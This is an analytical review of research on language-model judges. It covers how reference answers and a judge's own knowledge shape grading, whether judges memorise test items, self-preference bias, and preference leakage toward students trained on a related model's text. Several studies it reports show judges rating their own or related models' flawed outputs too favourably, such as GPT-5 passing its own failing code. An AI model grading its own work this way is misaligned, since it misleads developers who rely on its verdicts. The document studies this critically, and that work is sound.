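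This control result is odd, however, because the original reference contradicts the judge on these questions. If judges overrode every reference that contradicted them, they would have been less accurate with the original, and the gap would have been well below zero. The roughly equal accuracies suggest that judges override a reference only when they are confident, and they are presumably less confident on questions they get wrong. Some of the disagreements were also slight. For a word meaning the separation of church and state, the dataset has "separationism" and GPT-4o answered "secularism".

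Other results suggest that the gap depends on the judge's confidence. Gaps were small for facts that change quickly, which a judge is less likely to have learned firmly, and larger for facts that never change. SciQ, which is mostly settled science, produced the largest drops for most judges. When Lee and colleagues replaced people's names with very famous ones, every judge had a larger gap than with obscure ones. A judge that has learned a lot about Dwayne Johnson can be fairly confident that he didn't play the Elephant Man, but it may have learned nothing about Jeong Ji-u, one of the obscure replacements.

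Model size made no consistent difference. With random swaps on NQ-Open, Qwen-2.5 lost 23.7 points at 7 billion parameters, 30.4 at 32 billion and 24.2 at 72 billion. Training a model to reason at length before answering seems to matter more, at least in larger models. On SciQ, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. The gap was much smaller for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3, where the reasoning version lost 40.0 points and the ordinary version lost 44.3.

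Asking an ordinary model to reason did not have the same effect. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step widened its gap on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random swaps, though it narrowed the gap from 22.0 to 17.8 with plausible ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which this reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge had explicitly overridden the reference. In the Mowgli example, GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was incorrect and that the answer, which repeated the mistake, was therefore incorrect too. Telling the judge to rely only on the reference helped more with random swaps, but still left a gap of 34.1 points.

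GPT-5, the newest judge Lee and colleagues tested, never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset. That result is hard to reconcile with their claim that the failure is a fundamental limitation of language-model judges. A developer who uses a current frontier model as a judge can probably expect results closer to GPT-5's than to GPT-4o's. The problem is more serious for small open models, which are cheaper to run over millions of answers.

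### When the judge's knowledge helps

The swapped-reference experiment counts a verdict as right if it follows the reference, even when the reference is false. A developer who wants true labels may prefer a judge that overrules a false reference, because real references contain mistakes. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for math and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. They also gave judges deliberately false references. In some cases a judge identified the error and graded the answer correctly, but more often a judge that accepted an answer contradicting the reference had made a reasoning error, such as claiming that the two agreed.

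Krumdick and colleagues' main experiment measured how much a judge depends on knowing the answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, for example on how a lease should appear in a company's accounts. Six language models answered these and the MT-Bench questions. Human annotators graded the answers, and for the finance questions the annotators were the same professionals who wrote them. Five of the models then served as judges, so the researchers knew whether each judge had been able to answer the question it was grading.

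In one test, the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair in which only one was correct. The researchers measured agreement with the human graders by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Without a reference answer, GPT-4o scored 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on those it had missed. The gap was wider for Phi 4, a 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.67 and −0.08.

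GPT-4o's trouble grading answers to questions it had missed seems to have come mostly from not knowing the correct answers, since it scored 0.83 on those questions when the prompt included an expert's reference. Questions a judge misses are also harder, which may make wrong answers to them more difficult to spot. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) provides similar evidence from three judges, whose F1 scores were between 0.34 and 0.48 with the source material and about 0.2 without it.

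A wrong reference can be worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the five judges was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with a human one and 0.21 with one that an editor had made subtly wrong. A reference taken from an unrelated question did not lower agreement (0.50), presumably because the judges could detect that it was irrelevant.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the ability to judge answers is largely independent of the ability to produce them. They tested eleven judges on 21 tasks, asking whether single answers by weaker models were correct. At first, the results look much like those of Krumdick and colleagues. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89 on questions it could answer and 33 on those it couldn't. (F1 combines the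 share of "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of correct answers that the judge finds.)

As Lin and colleagues explain, this comparison is misleading because the weaker models also did better on the questions the judge could answer, and judges tend to mark answers correct. Suppose a judge marks every answer correct without reading them. If 70% of the answers are right on the questions it knows and 20% are right on the others, its F1 scores are 82 and 33. The judge would appear to depend heavily on its own knowledge even though it used none. The pairs in *No Free Labels* avoid this problem because each contains exactly one correct answer, so being lenient doesn't raise a judge's score.

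Lin and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between a judge answering a question correctly and grading an answer to it correctly, controlling for whether that answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. They call this weak, but correlations between yes-or-no outcomes can look small even when the practical difference is large. If a judge can answer 75% of the questions, and grades 85% of answers correctly on those but only 58% on the rest, the correlation is 0.28. Knowing the answer could therefore still help a judge substantially, though not as much as the F1 scores suggest.

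Both studies also tried giving the judge its own answer as the reference. This ties the verdict more closely to that answer, which improves grading if the answer is right and worsens it otherwise. GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it had missed. Lin and colleagues found that the method improved grading on MMLU-Pro once the judge could answer more than half of the questions itself, and they note that this threshold will differ between datasets.

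A judge's own accuracy on the questions is therefore worth measuring before anyone relies on its verdicts. If that accuracy is low, giving the judge a checked reference answer works better than using a larger judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference could grade better than GPT-4o without one. A model can also write the reference, provided people verify it. GPT-4o's own answers, once verified, gave an average agreement of 0.61, not far below the 0.69 for human references.

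### Knowing the fact or remembering the test item

None of these experiments shows that a judge had seen the test questions. GPT-4o could have learned about Shere Khan from the book, the films or plot summaries without seeing the Mowgli question in NQ-Open. Knowing a fact helps a judge with any question about it, including new ones. If a judge has instead memorized a particular test question, that helps only with that question, so its results on public questions will overstate how well it grades new ones.

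Testing a judge on material from after its training can help show whether it relies on memory. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) uses a judge to pick out the main results of mathematics papers, which would be easier if the judge had already read them. The study repeats the task on 1,418 papers posted after the release of the judge, Qwen2.5-32B. The judge scored 0.702 on these and 0.674 on the older papers. It evidently didn't need to remember the papers to do the task, although the newer papers may have been easier, which would hide a modest benefit from memory.

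Tests in which models answer questions rather than judge answers show how much the choice of questions can matter. In *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 72.6% on questions whose source was newer than its training data and 51.0% on older ones. Seeing a source in training can hardly have lowered the model's score by 22 points, so the newer questions must have been easier or different in some other way. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found the reverse in forecasting. Models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on events settled before their training cutoff, and two Gemini models also gave more extreme probabilities for those events. But a model can know how an election ended without having seen the forecasting question, so this difference mostly reflects knowledge of outcomes.

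Another approach is to give the same items to different judges. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) had several models rate the contributions of accepted and rejected papers from a 2024 machine learning conference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only judge whose training data ran well past the conference's deadline, agreed most closely with the real decisions. Its training data may have included information about the accepted papers, but it was also a newer model, and the comparison covered only 16 groups of papers.

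Combining the two approaches would give stronger evidence. If several judges with different cutoffs graded the same dated items, differences in difficulty would affect all the judges equally, and a judge's general ability would affect its scores on both old and new items. If each judge's accuracy relative to the others then dropped on items dated after its own cutoff, that would be good evidence of exposure. The drop still wouldn't show whether a judge had memorized the earlier items or had only learned the facts behind them, unless the new items asked about old facts.

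Researchers can also look for memorized text directly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) gave eleven essay-scoring judges the first 150 words of public student essays and checked whether they reproduced the rest more closely than they did for newly generated essays. None of the 22 combinations of judge and essay collection showed unusual overlap. The study treats this as weak evidence, since a judge may recognize an essay or remember its score without being able to recite it.

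Rewriting the material is another option. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examined judges that rate how relevant a passage is to a search query, using public collections whose human ratings the judges may have seen. The judges also overrated passages that the researchers had summarized, expanded or otherwise altered, which were unlikely to have been in the training data. Memory of specific query-passage pairs therefore can't fully explain the inflated scores.

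The cleanest comparison comes from a study in which researchers controlled which problems the judges trained on. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct solution to competition math problems, using good and bad verdicts written by GPT-4o. They then tested the judges on new solutions, both to problems from the training set and to problems the judges had not trained on. A verdict counted as right only if the judge picked the correct solution in both orders of presentation.

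Before this training, Mistral-24B scored 37.7% on the first set of problems and 38.0% on the second, so the two were about equally difficult for it. After training, it scored 79.1% on the first set, whose problems it had seen, and 69.7% on the second. Having seen a problem added about 9 points, even though every solution was new. About three quarters of the improvement carried over to unseen problems, although Singh and colleagues present the result as a failure to generalize. Smaller judges mostly gained less from having seen a problem, and on MMLU-Pro the difference for Mistral-24B was 3.4 points.

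The judge may have learned the final answers to the training problems, which would make new solutions easier to check. If so, the benefit should be small or absent on open-ended prompts, which have no single answer to remember. Exposure in pretraining may also have a smaller effect, since these judges were trained on the math problems three times, with a verdict each time, while a problem on a web page may appear only once and without any solutions to compare.

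## Self-preference and the pull of familiar text

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) presents a typical case of self-preference, in which a judge rates its own text higher than its quality warrants. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that a language model can't see the objects around the user, then named ten blue items, while GPT-3.5 gave only a list. A human voter preferred the plain list, and so did GPT-3.5 when it acted as the judge, but GPT-4 chose its own answer.

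GPT-4 is unlikely to have trained on this exact answer, but it had presumably trained on many others with the same disclaimer, so any exposure here is to a style. The judge may favor that style because it resembles text the judge has learned to predict, but a judge can also choose its own answer because that answer is better, or because it can't tell which answer is better. An early paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), called a judge's bias toward its own answers "self-enhancement bias", but had too little data, and differences too small, to determine whether the judges showed it.

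### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token before seeing it. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p(token, given the prompt and all earlier tokens))

A model has a perplexity of 2 on a text if it gives every token a probability of one half, and 20 if it gives every token one twentieth. Pretraining lowers a model's perplexity on its training text, so text that resembles the training data usually has low perplexity. A model's own answers also have low perplexity, because it writes them by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability.

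Low perplexity is a reasonable measure of how familiar a text is to a model, but a poor test of whether the model was trained on it, because a model may easily predict a sentence it has never seen.

### Recognition or familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two collections that included human-written summaries. Each model was then given one of its own summaries and one from another source, and was asked to pick the better one in one test and the one it had written in another. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time without special training.

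The study had no human ratings of these summaries, but its scores show some bias. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 60% of the time, at least one of those shares must be too high, because unbiased shares would add up to 100%. In the study, the two shares added up to more than 100% for every pair of models.

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, using 500 articles. Both became more than 90% accurate, and self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition. As a control, the researchers trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or number of vowels. Self-preference and recognition had the same relationship in these copies. The researchers take this as evidence that the correlation isn't a simple side effect of the training, but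 we'd expect the same result if a third factor, such as the model's general confidence, affected both scores. They acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

Wataoka and colleagues proposed familiarity instead. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote, and had eight of the chatbots judge the same answers. Their measure was:

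bias = (how often the judge picks its own answer when the voter did) − (how often the judge picks the other answer when the voter did)

GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The difference between these rates, 0.52, was the largest bias among the eight models.

To test the role of familiarity, the researchers grouped pairs of answers by the difference in the judge's perplexity. Four of the six judges favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than voters did, and to about the same degree whether or not they had written one of the answers. If familiarity explains the bias, a judge favors its own text only because that text is usually the most familiar to it. The researchers could not test this explanation on GPT-4, which had the largest bias, or on GPT-3.5, because OpenAI did not make their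 perplexities available.

GPT-4's measured bias of 0.52 may also reflect noisy, lopsided votes rather than self-preference. Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and individual votes are noisy. Suppose most people would prefer GPT-4's answer in 95% of pairs, and each voter sides with the majority 90% of the time. A fair judge that always picked the majority's choice would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 32% of the votes against it. Its measured bias would be 0.67, higher than GPT-4's.

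The same arithmetic gives a negative bias for a weak model whose answers usually lose, and three weak open models did score below zero. One of them, oasst-pythia-12b, was also one of the four judges that strongly preferred low-perplexity text. Its own answers were more predictable to it than other models' answers, so familiarity should have given it a positive bias.

### Separating bias from quality

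Researchers can measure how often a judge is right to prefer itself by using tasks with checkable answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming. Models that were better at a task chose their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8. In the math pairs with exactly one correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer, but it also chose its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong.

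Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the majority verdict of three other language models as a "gold" judgment. Their DBG score is the difference between the biased judge and the gold one:

DBG = (share of comparisons the judge awards to its own answers) − (share the gold judges award to those answers)

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if a judge's score for its own answer is the answer's quality plus a bias, the judge prefers that answer with probability sigmoid(quality gap + bias). An unbiased judge prefers it with probability sigmoid(quality gap). The difference between the two probabilities, averaged over prompts, is zero when the bias is zero, however good the judge's answers are.

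In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B awarded itself 52.3% of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama awarded Qwen 50.0%. The gold judges awarded Qwen 54.5%, which gave it a DBG score of −2.2 points. If anything, then, Qwen slightly underrated itself, even though it awarded itself more wins than Llama did. The gold judges are imperfect, and agreed with human annotators on 74% of prompts in a check of 100.

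The size of a DBG score is harder to interpret than its sign. A bias of 0.5 adds 12 points if the two answers are equally good, but less than 2 points if the judge's answer is better by 3 on the same scale, because the judge would have won nearly every comparison anyway. A high score can also come from incompetence rather than bias. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, while the 14-billion-parameter version had 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but a judge that chose at random would also score 42 if its answers deserved only 8% of the wins, because it would award itself half of them.

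The same problem affects Qwen2.5-72B's 86%. Judges are much worse at grading questions they can't answer, as Krumdick and colleagues showed, and these are by definition questions that Qwen got wrong. It may have found the wrong solution convincing no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model:

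excess = (probability of choosing its own inferior answer over a better one) − (probability of choosing another model's inferior answer over the same better one)

| Judge | Task | Chose its own inferior answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
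| Gemma-2-9B | Open-ended prompts (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-ended prompts (AlpacaEval) | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

After this subtraction, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons. The summary comparisons repeated the setup from Panickssery and colleagues, and in them GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries less often than it chose other models' inferior summaries.

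Most of the drop in measured self-preference comes from no longer counting guesses as bias. A judge that guesses picks its own wrong answer half the time, which counts as 50% self-preference before the correction and zero after it. The drop therefore doesn't mean that self-preference is only a tenth as serious as people thought. The two largest judges still show an excess of about 20 points on MMLU, which is a serious problem for anyone using their verdicts as labels.

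The control may also subtract part of the effect of familiarity. Another model's wrong solution can be nearly as predictable to the judge as the judge's own. If the judge favors predictable text, it will favor both solutions, and the subtraction will cancel the shared part of that preference. Roytburg and colleagues measured how much a judge favors its own text, which is narrower than its preference for familiar text in general.

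Having judges reason before they give a verdict may not reliably reduce self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that long reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent benefits, and the Qwen judges tended to favor their own answers more.

### Checkable rubric items

Many developers now have a judge mark an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that the answer either meets or fails. This ought to leave less room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve judges, which also wrote the outputs, on two sets of criteria that a program can check. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas". In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the judge has to say whether a piece of code would pass a particular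 test. The researchers looked only at criteria that an output had failed:

ratio = (share of failed criteria the judge marks as met in its own outputs) / (average share it marks as met in unrelated models' outputs)

A lenient judge raises both the numerator and denominator of this ratio, so leniency alone leaves it near 1. On LiveCodeBench, most judges had ratios significantly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.78 and Qwen3-4B scored 2.21. GPT-5 had by far the highest ratio, at 20.15. It passed 128 of the 337 tests (38%) that its own code had failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models' code. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant.

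GPT-5 rarely fails these tests, so its failures may be unusually subtle. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared it with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both models' code had failed. GPT-5's ratio was still 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3-235B. This controls for the difficulty of the test but not for the kind of mistake. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the code, it may misread it the same way when it judges the code. It would then approve its own mistake and catch Claude's, even if it neither recognized its own work nor found it familiar.

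The researchers also tested both explanations directly on the nine judges with public weights, which excluded GPT-5. To test familiarity, they divided all outputs into quarters by the judge's perplexity and recalculated the ratio within each quarter. A judge's own outputs and unrelated outputs in the same quarter should be about equally familiar to it, so the ratio should fall to 1 if familiarity explained the whole effect. Only the lowest quarter is informative, because few of a judge's own outputs fall in the others. To test recognition, they asked each judge whether it had written each output, then split the judge's own outputs by its answer.

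| Criteria | Ratio in the lowest-perplexity quarter | Ratio for own outputs it recognized | Ratio for own outputs it did not recognize |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On LiveCodeBench, self-preference persists within the most familiar quarter of outputs, which is evidence that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. The evidence is weaker on HealthBench, where the 1.03 is statistically significant but tiny, and on IFEval, which shows no self-preference in that quarter. Familiarity also varies within the quarter, and the judge's own text is probably at the most predictable end, so some difference in familiarity remains even on LiveCodeBench.

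The recognition results look stronger, particularly for code, where judges graded their own outputs more harshly than unrelated ones when they didn't recognize the outputs as their own. But nobody assigned recognition at random. If a judge mistakes incorrect code for correct code, it will pass the code and may, for the same reason, also say that it wrote it. It would help to know whether judges are equally lenient toward other models' code that they wrongly identify as their own.

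The LiveCodeBench ratio also varied with output length. Across all twelve judges, it was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Long programs are harder to check, so this fits the view that self-preference does the most harm when the judge is unsure.

On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective and the reference is a majority vote of five judges, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Ratios fell on both sides of 1, from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.54 for GPT-5.

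*Fairness or Fluency?* by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied familiarity without using any text the judges had written. Judges compared multiple-choice answers in different languages and appeared to have a real but modest preference for predictable text. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation. Even at the same perplexity difference, the judge examined most closely leaned toward English over Chinese.

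### Taking away the style, then adding a label

Text that a model writes normally also has that model's style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated style from authorship by having models choose text instead of writing it. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a shared pool of 200 ready-made sentences, and did this 30 times. The 300 selections contain none of the models' own wording, but the models' tastes were recognizable enough that a simple classifier could identify which model made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

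The same ten models then rated every selection from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made it. In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, and Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model in which a score depends on the judge's severity, the quality of the selecting model's choices, the particular selection, and a bonus for the judge's own work. The estimated bonus was 0.18 points with all ten judges and 0.003 after the researchers dropped two judges that gave almost everything the same score.

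Dropping judges after seeing their scores calls for some caution, but there is good reason to do so here, because a judge that gives nearly everything a 6 will appear to favor its own selections if the other judges rate them poorly. An alternative analysis kept all ten judges and let the bonus differ between them. It found no significant average effect but large differences between judges, so an average near zero doesn't mean every judge was fair.

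In the second experiment, the researchers paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and labeled each as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. Calling a selection the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points over calling it another model's, while the true source made almost no difference (0.02). All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, and six of them both raised scores under that label and lowered them under the other. Panickssery and colleagues had seen a similar reversal when they swapped the labels on news summaries, but only for the GPT models and in one of the two collections.

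In a follow-up with research proposals, the effect on the overall score was smaller, at 0.20 points on a 10-point scale. Telling a judge that it was the author raised its ratings of novelty but lowered its ratings of feasibility.

The blind experiment shows that a judge doesn't favor its own taste in story elements, but it doesn't show whether a judge favors its own wording. All the sentences came from the same pool, and the researchers shuffled their order, so the judge's own selections had little or no advantage in perplexity. Chae and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that these results count against familiarity because a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. The label effect can't come from exposure to the text, because the text was identical under both labels. Developers can avoid this effect by not telling a judge who wrote each text, although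 this is difficult when a model revises its own drafts.

### How much comes from exposure

The best evidence on exposure comes from experiments that change how familiar the answers are. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B without chat training fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same chat conversations. When each of the resulting models compared its own answers with the other's, their scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the standard chat versions, which were trained on different data.

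Both changes made the other model's answers more like the judge's own, as the familiarity explanation requires. They also made the judge's own answers harder to recognize, so the results don't show which of the two explanations is right. The second comparison is less precise because the standard chat versions differ in training method as well as data. Exposure could play a part under either explanation, since recognizing a style presumably depends on having learned it.

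No study has measured how much of self-preference comes from exposure. On checkable tasks, judges prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are better. When a judge does vote for its own inferior answer, about nine times in ten it would have voted for another model's inferior answer too. Exposure to a style could explain much of the bias that remains in small chat models, which is a few points. Larger judges show an excess of around 20 points on some tasks. There, it is at least as plausible that the judge is repeating its own misunderstanding of the question, and no experiment has ruled this out.

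A common precaution is to reserve one model for judging, so that it never grades its own answers. This removes self-preference in the strict sense, but *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that the bias may persist because different models train on overlapping text.

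## Judges related to the model that wrote the training data

A judge can also favor answers that it did not write. Suppose GPT-4o writes thousands of training answers, a small model learns to imitate them, and GPT-4o then compares this student's answers with a rival's. GPT-4o may favor the student because the student has learned to write somewhat like it. This is not self-preference, since GPT-4o wrote neither answer. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave its name to this bias, in which a judge favors a student because the student learned from text that the judge or a related model wrote.

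Developers can easily create this situation by accident, since they tend to use the strongest model they can get both to write training data and to grade the result. Li and colleagues found students of GPT-4 and its relatives, such as Vicuna and Alpaca, on three popular tests that used GPT-4 as the judge. They distinguish three relations between the judge and the model that wrote the training data:

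- Same model: GPT-4o writes the training answers and grades the student.
- Inheritance: one of the two models descends from the other, because a developer trained it further or trained a new model on its output.
- Same family: the two are different versions or sizes in one line, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and probably share much of their design and training data.

### A score for the disagreement between two judges

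Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. Both base models had only been pretrained, since chat training might already have exposed them to another model's output. The three models that wrote the training answers then each judged every pair of trained models with the same base, comparing their responses to the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0.

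For judges A and B, each with its own student, the preference leakage score is:

excess for A = (A's win rate for A's student − average) / average, where the average is over the win rates that A and B give A's student

score = (excess for A + excess for B) / 2

Suppose judge A gives its own student 70% of the wins, judge B gives A's student 50%, and there are no ties. The average for A's student is 60%, so the excess for A is 10/60, or 16.7%. B's student gets 30% from A and 50% from B, so its average is 40% and the excess for B is 10/40, or 25%. The score is the mean of the two excesses, 20.8%.

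| Judges | Students | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | Mistral-7B | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama and Gemini | Qwen-2.5-14B | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| Llama and Gemini | Mistral-7B | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | Mistral-7B | −1.5% | 1.4% |

Both judges grade the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students can't produce a positive score on its own. A positive score requires each judge to rate its own student more favorably than the other judge does.

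The size of the score is harder to interpret because it depends partly on how evenly matched the students are. Without ties, the score equals the gap between the win rates the two judges give a student, divided by 4a(1 − a), where a is the average of those two rates. When the students are evenly matched, the divisor is about 1, so the score is about equal to the gap. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's student, and Gemini gave the same Mistral student 36.8%, a gap of 18.3 points and a score of 18.4%. Llama and Gemini had a smaller gap, 16.9 points, but a higher score, 19.8%, because their students were less evenly matched.

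Ties inflate the score further on Arena-Hard, where the judges declared a tie in roughly a third of comparisons. AlpacaEval has no ties. A tie counts as a win for neither student, which makes the averages smaller and the percentages larger. Counting a tie as half a win for each student lowers the 28.7% for GPT-4o and Gemini to 17.7%, about the same as on AlpacaEval, and the 37.1% to 25.6%. Much of the difference between the benchmarks therefore comes from how ties are counted, though Li and colleagues suggest that scores are higher on Arena-Hard because its questions are harder.

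The judge's instructions also affect the scores. When the researchers reworded the Arena-Hard prompt, the 28.7% score rose to 38.7%, so a difference of a few points between two scores means little. The contrast between the pairs with Gemini and the pair without it is much more reliable. A bootstrap test on Arena-Hard found significant leakage in every pair with Gemini and none between GPT-4o and Llama. When the researchers added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth judge, the average scores were 10 to 15% for its pairs with GPT-4o and Gemini, and about zero for its pair with Llama.

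### What human labels add

The score shows that two judges disagree in a particular direction, but not which of them is wrong. In the 70–50 example, only A is biased if people would give A's student 50% of the wins, and only B is biased if they would give it 70%.

Li and colleagues had three annotators compare the Mistral students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions and took the majority vote. The paper's first version gives the judges' figures alongside:

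| First student vs. second student | People | GPT-4o | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's vs. Gemini's | 53.0% | 58.4% | 40.2% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o's vs. Llama's | 62.0% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 72.1% |
| Llama's vs. Gemini's | 36.0% | 46.0% | 17.1% | 39.0% |

Each figure is the first student's share of the wins. Gemini gave its own student 13 percentage points more than people did in one contest and 19 points more in the other. GPT-4o gave its student 5 to 6 points more than people did. Llama gave its student 3 points more in the contest with Gemini's student, but 10 points less in the contest with GPT-4o's. Li and colleagues conclude that Gemini is the most biased toward its students and Llama the least.

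The evidence that GPT-4o favors its own student is weak. In the contest with Llama's student, both other judges gave GPT-4o's student a larger share than GPT-4o did. The evidence that Gemini favors its own is stronger but not conclusive, because Gemini also differed from people by 14 points in the one contest where it had no student. Gemini seems to exaggerate the lead of whichever student people preferred, which could explain much of the 19-point difference. That tendency can't explain the first contest, where people slightly preferred GPT-4o's student and Gemini clearly preferred its own. With only 100 questions, each human percentage is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction.

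The human labels also show that a score near zero doesn't mean the judges are accurate, because a bias that two judges share cancels out of the score. GPT-4o and Llama largely agreed about each other's students, yet both rated GPT-4o's student higher than people did.

A comparison of public leaderboards provides weaker evidence. AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena did, which ranks models by human votes. The comparison covered about 40 models, and a shift this small could easily have other causes.

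### Which conditions increase the leakage

The remaining experiments mostly used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, whose average score across the two tests was 23.6%.

| Relation between writer and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related version | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version | 2.8% |

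Li and colleagues tested inheritance by training a fresh copy of Mistral on answers written by each trained student, then asking the original GPT-4o and Gemini to judge the new students. The new students had never trained on text from either judge, but the score barely fell. To catch this, a developer would have to check both which model wrote the training data and what that model had been trained on.

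In the family tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash still wrote the data, but related models judged it. The score was 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and 2.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in design and training data. But the older judges were also weaker, and two judges that both miss a lot may disagree less for that reason alone.

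The score depends heavily on how the student learns. It was the 23.6% when students imitated the writers' answers. When students trained first on human-written answers and then, using DPO, on the writers' verdicts about pairs of answers, it was 5.2%. With four sample answers in the prompt and no training, it was −2.7%. Li and colleagues present this as a comparison of learning methods, but the DPO students also learned from different material, because the writers only chose between two answers and gave them no text to imitate. The DPO version is closer to RLAIF, so the large scores apply mainly to students that copy a model's answers. A student that learns from verdicts can still pick up a labeler's preferences, particularly over many rounds of training, and this experiment had only one round.

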